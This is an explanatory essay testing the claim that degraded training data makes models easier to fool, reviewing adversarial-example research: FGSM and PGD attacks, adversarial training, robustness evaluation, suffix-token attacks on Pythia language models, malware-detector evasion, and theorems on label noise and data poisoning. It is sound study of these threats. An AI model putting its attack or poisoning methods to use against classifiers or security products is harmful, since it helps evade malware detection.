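# Does degraded training data make AI models easier to fool with adversarial inputs?

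## The claim and how it can be tested

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples. A malware detector, for instance, learns from files that people have labelled malicious or harmless, and it will usually make more mistakes if many of those labels are wrong. Someone can also turn a trained model's correct answer into a wrong one by deliberately altering the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the attack evasion. Some security commentators say that degraded training data makes a model easier to fool in this way.

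In *Model collapse*, a TechRadar opinion article, the chief executive of the security company CyCognito wrote that AI models degraded by training on the output of earlier AI systems "may become more susceptible to adversarial attacks", and that their worse performance "could make them easier to manipulate or fool". The author hedges both statements and infers the vulnerability from the worse performance. The article cites no experiment in which anyone attacked such a model.

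That inference is the weak point. In the same list of risks, the author warns that a degraded threat detector may miss real threats, but those can include malicious files that nobody tailored to the detector. A detector is easier to fool only if attackers can also more easily alter the files it does catch so that they get past it. A model could make more mistakes without becoming easier to attack in this way, so evidence of more mistakes is not enough to show greater vulnerability to attack.

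### What counts as degraded data

Training data is degraded when it represents the task worse than it could, which can happen in several different ways. Some labels may be wrong (label noise). In experiments, researchers often add uniform noise, which makes every example equally likely to be affected, whereas human noise consists of the mistakes annotators actually make. Data can also include poor examples, which have correct labels but are blurred, for example, or atypical of what the model will encounter in use.

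Synthetic data comes from a generative model. When successive generative models are trained on their predecessors' output, quality and diversity fall, which is the "model collapse" described in the TechRadar article. In one experiment described in Scientific American, recognisable pictures of flowers and birds had turned into blurs by the third model in the series. Outdated data was sound when it was collected, but the world has since changed (concept drift), for example because malware authors have changed their methods.

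Poisoned data contains examples that an attacker planted or altered before or during training, possibly to cause a particular error later. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, treats poisoning and evasion as separate classes. An attacker can use both, but a successful poisoning does not by itself show that ordinary evasion has become easier.

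The TechRadar article is about synthetic data. There is no obvious reason why a result for synthetic data should also hold for wrong labels, or why a result for wrong labels should hold for old malware samples.

### How an attacker fools a finished model

How easily a model can be fooled depends on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, advises researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in advance. In image recognition, the goal is often to cause any wrong answer, and the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, ε is commonly 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

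A malware author has a narrower goal, since the only useful error is a malicious file classified as harmless. The author can also make large changes to the file, as long as the program still does its harm. Results for small pixel changes may therefore not apply to security products. Carlini and colleagues think that resistance to small changes does not imply resistance to realistic attackers, but that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

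Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely, including its parameters (the numbers set during training). A black-box attacker knows nothing about its inner workings and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, places grey-box attackers between the two. They might know where the training data came from. An adversarial example that works on one model often works on another, so a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and submit the resulting examples to the real target.

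*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a model. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If an attacker changes every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. With ε at 0.01 and m at 0.1, the score rises by 0.01 for an input with ten values and by 10 for one with ten thousand, though each value changes by the same amount. Tiny changes can therefore have a large effect on inputs with many values, such as images and program files.

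Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at a quarter of the range from white to black, the model misclassified 99% of attacked digits, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. It was trained on a standard dataset that had not been degraded. Since an accurate model can be this vulnerable without degraded data, the question is whether degraded data makes the weakness worse.

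A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker uses its gradient instead. Training relies on a loss, L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the direction and rate at which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of size ε in that direction:

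$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. A single step assumes that the best direction stays the same all the way, which is often false. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

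The step size is α, and Π is the projection that gives the method its name. If a step leaves the permitted range around the original input, Π moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the range.

How robust a network appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with an ε of 8. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Black-box attacks did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% on examples built with seven steps of PGD on an independently trained copy. On examples from a copy trained only on unaltered images, it was 86.0%, close to the accuracy without any attack.

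That network had already gone through adversarial training, which is the main defence. At each stage of training the defender attacks the current model, gives the altered inputs their correct labels and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

which means: find the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible when an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change δ to every input. With their simpler FGSM version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

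Adversarial training is also a counterexample to the TechRadar author's inference. After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' network for recognizing handwritten digits was 99.2% accurate on unaltered digits but only 6.4% accurate under FGSM. After adversarial training, the same design was slightly less accurate on unaltered digits, at 98.8%, but scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest version of PGD. So a less accurate model can be much harder to fool. This result is only weak evidence about degraded data, because adversarial training lowers accuracy for other reasons, but it does rule out a general law that worse performance brings greater vulnerability.

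### Separating mistakes from successful attacks

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the distinction into exact form for models that choose between two classes. They define robust error as the probability that a random input has at least one misclassified point within distance ε, the input itself included. (Other researchers call the same quantity adversarial risk.) An input can count towards it in two ways. Either the model gets the unaltered input wrong, or the model gets it right but a wrong answer lies within the attacker's reach. No input can do both, so the two shares simply add up:

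$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Clean error is the ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of *all* inputs that the model classifies correctly when unaltered but incorrectly when attacked. These inputs lie close to the boundary where the model's answer changes, which gives the error its name. Researchers estimate boundary error with an attack such as PGD. An attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the estimate is a lower bound.

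Attack success rate is the share of *correctly classified* inputs that the attack turns into errors. It equals boundary error divided by clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show that clean error and boundary error can differ widely. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, cut into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates from each stripe to the next. The best possible classifier has a clean error of 0, but its boundary error is 1 because every number lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always succeed. A useless classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of one half, but its boundary error is 0 because its answer does not depend on the input. Its robust error is therefore one half, lower than the best classifier's 1. The problem is artificial, but bad data could similarly push a real model towards giving the same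 answer whatever the input, which by some measures would make it harder to attack.

Less extreme cases are more confusing. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 malware files, and A was trained on good data and B on degraded data. A catches 95 of the files, and 45 after the malware authors alter all 100. B catches 70 before the alterations and 25 after.

| | Detector A | Detector B (degraded data) |
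|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 95 | 70 |
| Caught after the attack | 45 | 25 |
| Missed in total after the attack | 55 | 75 |
| Detections lost to the attack | 50 | 45 |
| Attack success rate | 53% | 64% |

B misses more files than A in total. Its 75 misses consist of 30 ordinary mistakes and 45 successful attacks, while A's 55 consist of 5 ordinary mistakes and 50 successful attacks. B loses fewer detections to the attack because it had fewer to begin with, 70 against A's 95. Its attack success rate is still higher, at 64% against 53%.

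The company that relies on the detector cares most about total misses. The attack success rate is more useful to a malware author whose file the detector currently catches, and it is closest to the ordinary meaning of "easier to fool." The number of lost detections measures the damage added by the attack. If B had kept 35 detections after the attack instead of 25, it would still have missed more files in total than A (65 against 55), but its attack success rate would have been 50%, slightly below A's. Judging by total misses alone would then have led to the wrong conclusion that B was easier to fool.

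Attack success rate can also mislead, by making B look sturdier than it is. The 70 files that B catches may well be the blatant ones, which are harder to disguise, so A and B would be attacked with different sets of files. A fairer comparison uses only the files that both detectors catch before the attack. Readers should also check how a paper defines the rate, because, as Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly. If every miss after the attack counts as a success, B's rate becomes 75%, but 30 percentage points of that come from files B already missed before the attack.

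### What a convincing test needs

The best experiment changes only one fault in the training data and increases it in steps, for example by mislabeling 10% of the examples, then 20%, then 40%. Comparing only perfect data with ruined data would not show what happens at the levels found in practice. The test data must stay sound throughout. Isolating one fault is difficult because a set of old malware samples, for instance, may also be smaller than a new one or have worse labels. Xiong and colleagues similarly complain that most papers in their survey study one property of the data at a time, although many properties are difficult to change independently. They add that most of the experiments use only images.

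The model and the training recipe have to stay the same as well. Mądry and colleagues found that a larger network resisted one-step attacks better even without adversarial training, so comparing a small model trained on bad data with a large model trained on good data couldn't isolate the effect of the data. In their digit experiment, two training methods gave results of 6.4% and 95.6% with the same network design, so a difference in recipe could easily hide the effect of the data.

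The attack must also be strong enough for each model it tests. Researchers have often used attacks that were too weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients were unusable. The original attacks failed because they relied on those gradients, even though adversarial examples still existed. The paper's better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

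Bad training data may well alter a model's confidence, and a standard attack such as PGD could then show a rise or fall in robustness that a more careful attack would not show. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes how this can happen. With the usual loss, the gradient PGD relies on shrinks as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1, until the computer rounds it to zero. In one CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient had become zero, so PGD barely worked. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

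Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD, another gradient-based method and one that needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack) than the original papers had reported for nearly all of them. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models. The 2026 paper *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* still uses AutoAttack to measure robustness. However, AutoAttack was built for image classifiers, and many malware detectors use decision trees, which have no gradient. Attackers need other methods for these detectors, such as adding features that are common in harmless files.

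A few simple checks can reveal a faulty test. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step, white-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a published evaluation that failed the first check, because the defended model scored higher against 100 steps of PGD than against a single step of FGSM. In a black-box test, if researchers build adversarial examples on a model trained on clean data and then try them on one trained on degraded data, the second model may resist only because it differs from the first. Attacking each model directly is safer.

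Finally, a study has to report both clean and robust accuracy on the same test inputs, because robust accuracy alone doesn't show how many detections the attack removed. Detector B, which lost 45 of its 70 detections, has a robust accuracy of 25%, but so would a detector that caught only 25 files to begin with and lost none.

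## Whether less accurate models are easier to fool: comparisons and a literature review

The TechRadar author assumes that worse performance makes a model easier to manipulate. If so, less accurate models should generally be easier to attack. Several research groups have compared finished models' accuracy with how easily they can be attacked. Their results conflict, partly because they chose different models.

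### Comparisons of image classifiers

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues found roughly the opposite of what the TechRadar author would predict. They attacked 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 41.5% for a very small network meant for phones to 82.7% for NASNet (2017). AlexNet (2012), the oldest, scored 56.9%.

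The attacks were FGSM, a repeated version of it that works much like PGD, and two methods that search for the smallest change that produces an error. In the main tests, the attacker had to make the model give a specific wrong answer, picked at random. The stronger attacks succeeded almost every time, so success rates were little use for comparing the models. Su and colleagues therefore measured how much an attacker had to change an image to succeed, and treated models that required larger changes as sturdier.

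They then took the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness and fitted a line to them:

$$\text{required change} = 0.062 + 0.029 \, \ln(\text{clean error})$$

The required change here is the largest alteration to any pixel value. By this formula, an attacker can fool NASNet, which has a clean error of 17.3%, with less than a third of the change needed to fool AlexNet, which has a clean error of 43.1%. The trend also held on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, so it did not arise from testing the more accurate models on harder images.

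The other twelve models fit the trend less well. One of the small phone networks had a clean accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, yet it was among the easiest of the 18 to fool, while AlexNet was the hardest. Within three families of networks, the deeper versions were slightly harder to fool, although most of them were also more accurate. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's design matters more than its size. Their line describes the best trade-off among the models of the time but does not show that making a model more accurate makes it easier to fool.

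Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the reverse correlation in a much larger comparison of 326 ImageNet models, where the more accurate models tended to be harder to fool. They averaged each model's accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks and divided the result by its clean accuracy, so ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks. They suggest that earlier findings were contradictory because the studies used fewer and older models.

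This correlation gives the TechRadar author some support, but it breaks down in the comparisons that Hesse and colleagues made between matched groups of models:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Share of accuracy kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 12% → 52% |
| Ordinary training to a 600-pass recipe | 79% → 80% | 12% → 47% |
| Image-only to vision-language models | 81% → 74% | 18% → 10% |
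| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 82% → 84% | 14% → 15% |
| Larger training set, transformers | 81% → 84% | 21% → 17% |

Adversarial training made models much harder to fool, while switching to vision-language models (which match images to written labels) made them easier to fool, even though both changes lowered accuracy to 74%. The 600-pass recipe, a long training schedule with other refinements, nearly quadrupled robustness and barely changed accuracy. Hesse and colleagues report very similar conclusions overall when they used AutoAttack, which lessens the concern that a weak attack explains such a large gain without adversarial training. The same recipe made models far worse at handling ordinary image corruption such as JPEG compression, under which they kept 6% of their accuracy, compared with 50% after ordinary training.

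Only the last two rows concern the training data. A larger training set made both kinds of network more accurate. It hardly changed the robustness of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Transformers, a newer design, became somewhat easier to fool, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Adversarial training reduces accuracy more when the model trains against a stronger attacker. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, trained ResNet-50, a common image network, against attackers of three strengths. Here ε limits the overall distance between the original and altered image, not the change to each pixel.

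| Attacker's limit in training (ε) | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% |

These figures measure only the accuracy lost through the training. Experiments such as those of Mądry and colleagues provide the evidence that the training makes models harder to fool.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that making a model robust can unavoidably lower its accuracy, however much data it has. They invented a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct label, say, 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, but its average is slightly above zero for one class and slightly below for the other.

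A single weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging many of them cancels most of the randomness. Suppose 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. For class +1, their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03, and a classifier that uses the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A shift that small cannot turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

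No classifier can avoid the conflict on this task. Take one with 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, and the classifier can afford to get at most a fifth of those wrong. In at least four-fifths of them, then, it must trust the weak features over the strong one. The attacker takes the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right, and shifts their weak features to resemble the opposite class. To the classifier, these look just like inputs with a misleading strong feature, so it gets at most a fifth of them right. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

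$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%.

On a task like this, degraded data could make a model harder to fool. If the fault hid the weak features but left the strong one intact, the model would have to rely on the strong one, which would make it much more robust at the loss of a few points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar with real handwritten digits. A model that learned only from the features most closely tied to the label was robust without adversarial training, and adding more features raised its accuracy but made it easier to fool.

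Sanyal and colleagues object that the invented task is set up so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Real photographs seem different, since people recognise them despite tiny alterations. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that image classes are well separated, so a classifier could be both. On this view, models are fragile because they learn poor representations (the internal descriptions of an input on which they base their answers).

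To test this, Sanyal and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with both broad and fine labels. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad labels and another on the fine ones, then added up the second network's fine-label scores within each broad label to get its broad predictions. The second network had the lower adversarial risk at every attack strength they tried. They also suggest another reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy. A network trained in the ordinary way memorises rare examples, such as an unusual kind of cat, which helps it classify similar test images, whereas an adversarially trained network tends not to learn them.

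Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that a model may get its accuracy from fragile features even where an accurate and robust classifier exists. The two groups disagree about whether the conflict is inherent in real data, but both accept that ordinary training can produce accurate models that are easy to fool. Neither argument implies that low accuracy by itself makes a model vulnerable.

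### Language models of different sizes

Developers often release a language model in several sizes, and comparing these is cleaner than comparing unrelated designs. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used the Pythia family, a set of models all trained on the same public collection of text. They turned models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, using 20,000 training examples for each task. Their main attack added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text, using gradients to find the ones most likely to change the model's answer. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

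Larger models were often harder to fool, but not always. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, clean accuracy rose from about 86% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, and the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%. When they judged which of two words was longer, clean accuracy rose from about 88% to 96%, but the larger models were no harder to fool. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

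Howe and colleagues found smaller differences between model sizes in a second family, Qwen2.5. The narrower range of sizes explains part of this. They suspect that the training data also contributed, because the dataset was huge and larger models had generated much of it, but the two families also differ in other ways.

Here, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image models, where it fell.

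More recent work also finds that larger models cope better with altered text, though the alterations were not optimised attacks. In *FLUKE* (2025), changes to the spelling of maths problems disrupted 10% of results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, but only 2% for the 70 billion and 405 billion versions. Adding negation still disrupted 18% at the largest size, compared with 22% at the smallest. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports tests on text split into tokens in unusual ways. On multilingual maths problems, models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters all scored 44 or 45 on normal text, yet the loss from random splitting fell from 21% for the smallest to 16% for the largest, so robustness can evidently improve without a matching gain in accuracy.

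### What researchers have found about training data

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of bad data. The Pythia models differ in size but share their original training text, and the 18 ImageNet classifiers differ mainly in design. The larger training set in Hesse and colleagues' comparison contained different images as well as more of them. A model may be inaccurate because it is small, because its developers trained it adversarially, or because its labels were wrong. These causes can have opposite effects on robustness, and a model's accuracy alone does not show which of them is responsible.

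Xiong and colleagues reviewed research on the training data itself. In May 2023, they searched leading conferences and journals and screened 4,359 papers, of which 71 were relevant. They found six more through the reference lists, making 77 in all.

The papers mostly agree about which properties of the data help an attacker. Training a robust model takes more examples than training one that is merely accurate, which theorists have proved for some simple cases, and unlabelled or generated examples can provide some of the extra. Models are less robust on classes that have far fewer examples than others. Inputs with more values are easier to attack, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. De Palma and colleagues proved that the change needed to fool a classifier is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values, so four times as many values would halve it.

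Models are also easier to fool where examples of a class are sparse or where different classes lie close together. Shafahi and colleagues found that models trained on handwritten digits were more robust than models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which they attribute to the digits being more densely packed. The difference remained after they enlarged the digit images to have as many pixel values as the photographs.

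Some kinds of degradation could plausibly produce these conditions. For example, synthetic data that lost its rarer examples would be sparser in those places. But the review offers little direct evidence about degraded data. Xiong and colleagues conclude that label noise is associated with higher adversarial risk, though their evidence on wrong labels in ordinary training comes mainly from the proofs and experiments of Sanyal and colleagues.

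The review also covers evidence against using accuracy as a stand-in for robustness. Ding and colleagues smoothed or saturated the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, which kept the images' meaning but changed the distribution of pixel values. Models trained on the altered digits became easier to fool and those trained on the altered photographs became harder, but clean accuracy stayed the same in both cases.

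Because the studies rely on images, it is uncertain how far their findings apply to security products. None of the 71 papers from the main search came from the four leading security conferences that Xiong and colleagues included. Malware detectors often record only whether a file has each feature on a list, so an attacker cannot change every value slightly, and the usual measures of distance between images do not describe the threat well. Many of the proofs assume simple bell-shaped distributions with the same amount of label noise in every class. Most papers also assume a white-box attacker, but Xiong and colleagues note that some changes to the data might protect a model against black-box attacks without stopping white-box ones.

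Studying one property of the data at a time can also be misleading. For example, removing features can make a model more robust by reducing the number of input values, but it can also bring the classes closer together, which makes the model less robust. Richardson and Weiss showed that a poor training method can leave a model vulnerable even when the data would allow a robust one. Xiong and colleagues leave open how to tell whether the data or the model is the main cause of vulnerability.

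## What has been proved about wrong labels and sample size

Sanyal and colleagues proved that wrong labels can leave a model open to attack even if it makes few ordinary mistakes. Xiong and colleagues relied mainly on this result when they linked label noise to adversarial risk. The proof applies to models that interpolate, meaning they fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Large neural networks can do this even when many labels are wrong. Later work extends the proof, and other theorists have worked out how many more training examples a model can need to be robust than to be accurate.

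### How one wrong label exposes its neighbours

Suppose a malware detector's training set contains a malicious file labelled harmless. A detector that interpolates must classify that file as harmless. If an attacker can alter a second malicious file to match the first, the detector will let the altered file through, even if it catches the unaltered version. One wrong label therefore exposes every malicious file that the attacker can change into the mislabelled one. It doesn't cause errors on nearby harmless files, because "harmless" is the correct label for them.

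A classifier can fit wrong labels without making mistakes on clean inputs. Sanyal and colleagues describe one that gives the right answer everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples. If inputs vary continuously, a new input has zero probability of exactly matching one of those examples, so clean error is zero. All of the classifier's robust error is then boundary error, which comes from attacks on inputs it classifies correctly.

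Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, had already proved a version of this for unlimited data. They assume that every input has some chance of receiving a wrong label, and that the interpolating classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as its training set grows. Each mislabelled example is surrounded by a small region where the classifier gives wrong answers. As the training set grows, these regions cover a share of inputs that shrinks towards zero, but every input eventually has such a region arbitrarily close to it. According to *Fit without fear* (2021), an overview of the mathematics of interpolation, random changes to an input will usually miss these regions, while a targeted attack can find them easily.

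These results concern whether a fooling input exists within the range of changes an attacker can make. The attacker still has to find it, and a gradient-based attack such as PGD has no gradient leading to a single misclassified point. In practice, the attacker needs the network to misclassify a wider area around that point, or needs to know which training examples have wrong labels.

Even a low rate of label noise can expose most inputs if the training set is large enough. Take a region small enough for an attacker to get from any point in it to any other, and suppose it holds 1% of the data, all from one class. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, each training example has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of being a mislabelled one in that region. The chance that a training set of m examples contains none is

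$$(1 - 0.0005)^m$$

which is about 8% for m = 5,000 and 0.7% for m = 10,000. A single mislabelled example exposes the whole region. If 100 such regions made up all the data, about 92 of them would be exposed on average with 5,000 examples and 99 with 10,000. With only 1% of labels wrong, it would take five times as much data to expose as many.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 of Sanyal and colleagues turns this arithmetic into a guarantee. Write ρ for the distance an attacker can move an input and η for the probability that a training label is wrong. Suppose that K balls of radius ρ/2 together hold at least a share c₁ of the data. (Any two points in such a ball are within ρ of each other.) Each ball must hold at least c₂/K of the data, and it must contain inputs from one class only. Then, if

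$$m \ge \frac{K}{\eta\, c_2} \log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least c₁, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 equal balls that hold all the data, c₁ and c₂ are both 1. With η and δ at 0.05, about 15,200 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable. This is more than the 10,000 above because here no region may escape.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, doubt that real data meets these conditions. They found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes were not much further apart than images from the same class. A ball big enough to hold a fair share of the images would therefore probably mix the classes. Smaller balls might each hold a single class, but covering the data would take many more of them, and the required number of examples rises with K.

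Their own Theorem 2 drops both conditions on the balls. It starts from any bounded, closed region C of the input space that has some probability of containing an input. That probability is μ(C), and N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover C, known as its covering number. If

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta} \log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has

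$$\text{adversarial risk} \ge \frac{\mu(C)}{4}$$

The factor of a quarter arises because the proof halves the probability in C twice. With two classes, at least half of that probability belongs to one of them, so the proof keeps only that class. It then ignores every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of what remains. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold no more than half of it. Each of the other balls holds enough probability that at least one of the m examples will almost certainly be mislabelled and fall inside it, which makes all the inputs of that class in the ball vulnerable to attack.

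For N = 100, μ(C) = 1 and η = δ = 0.05, Theorem 2 requires about 133,000 examples and guarantees a risk of at least 25%. Theorem 1 guarantees four times that risk with about a ninth as many examples, but only for equally probable balls with unmixed classes. If the least probable ball had only a twentieth of an equal share of the probability, Theorem 1 would require about 304,000 examples, more than Theorem 2 does.

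Since C can be any region, a small, dense one may give a useful guarantee from much less data. Suppose one ball covers a cluster containing 10% of inputs. Then N = 1 and μ(C) = 0.1, and with the same η and δ, about 5,900 examples guarantee a risk of at least 2.5%, regardless of how many values each input has.

Neither theorem compares a model trained on wrong labels with one trained on correct labels. An interpolating model can be robust if the labels are correct and the classes are well separated, but not if there are wrong labels and enough data. However, the model developers get from correct labels may be far from robust, like Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier. A guaranteed risk of 25% does not show that wrong labels would make such a model worse.

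### Why the guarantee does not reach real networks

Theorem 2 is almost useless for images because the covering number is so large. Each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel's range is divided into intervals, covering all possible combinations of pixel values takes the number of intervals raised to the power of 784. For an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 of its range, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem needs more than 10^784 examples. Five intervals per pixel would be enough, which lowers the covering number to about 10^548, but no dataset could come near either figure. Yet experiments on MNIST show a clear effect of wrong labels with 50,000 training images.

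Real images fill only a small part of that space, so the true covering number may be much lower. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could close the gap. If images varied in only k independent ways, halving the attacker's reach would multiply the required number of wrong labels by about 2^k. In earlier CIFAR-10 results, cutting the reach to a quarter multiplied the label noise needed for the same error under attack by only about seven. That implies a k below 2, which is far too low for photographs.

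A sharper proof cannot solve the problem without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a d-dimensional sphere, and the correct class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. Some interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk that approaches zero as d grows, even with 1.01^d training examples and any share of wrong labels. For inputs with 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. Random points on such a sphere are nearly always far apart, so an adversarial change to a new input can almost never reach a mislabelled point.

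Real networks must therefore do worse than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Their Theorem 7, for example, compares two types of classifier on inputs that all lie on a straight line in a plane, though an attacker can move them off the line. The first type is wrong only at the mislabelled points. In the second, each wrong label produces a T-shaped region of wrong answers. The foot of the T touches the line only at the mislabelled point, but its bar runs above a long section of the line, close enough for an attacker to push inputs up into it.

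Suppose the line is 100 units long, five points on it are mislabelled, and the attacker can move an input by 0.1 units. With the first type of classifier, each mislabelled point exposes 0.2 units of the line, or 1% in total. With the second type, if the bars are 4 units long, the five points expose up to 20%. Both classifiers have the same clean accuracy because they make mistakes on the line only at those five points.

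Paleka and Sanyal found a similar effect when they trained a small network on 50 artificial examples, a tenth of them mislabelled. Each example had three values, and the third hardly varied between examples. They concluded from plots of the network's answers that shifting the third value by less than 0.04 could change the network's answer for every input. Shifts of the same size in the other two values could change the answer only in small areas around the mislabelled examples. A test with so few examples can illustrate the idea but can't establish that large networks behave the same way.

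They conjecture, without proof, that wrong labels guarantee a substantial adversarial risk in networks with a single hidden layer, and that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and input values. Theory thus shows that the mechanism exists, but measuring its strength in real networks requires experiments.

### Random, planted and concentrated errors

So far the wrong labels have been spread at random. An attacker who poisons the training set could instead put them where they expose the most inputs, but Paleka and Sanyal proved that this has only a limited advantage over random placement.

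They compare a poisoner, who adds ηm mislabelled examples of their choice to a training set of m, with uniform noise at the same rate η in a training set of T examples. If T exceeds m by a factor of roughly log m, then

$$R^{\text{uniform}}_{2\rho} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, R^{\text{poisoner}}_{\rho}$$

where R is the adversarial risk and the subscript is the attacker's reach. So uniform noise does at least half as much damage, provided that the person attacking the finished model can move inputs twice as far.

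Each planted example exposes a ball of radius ρ around it. As in Theorem 2, the proof leaves out the emptiest balls and keeps enough to hold at least half of what the poisoner exposed. Random wrong labels will eventually fall into each remaining ball, but they may land near the edge, up to 2ρ from an input on the far side, so the reach has to double. The logarithm arises because the last few balls take a long time to hit, just as the last few cards in a set take the longest to collect.

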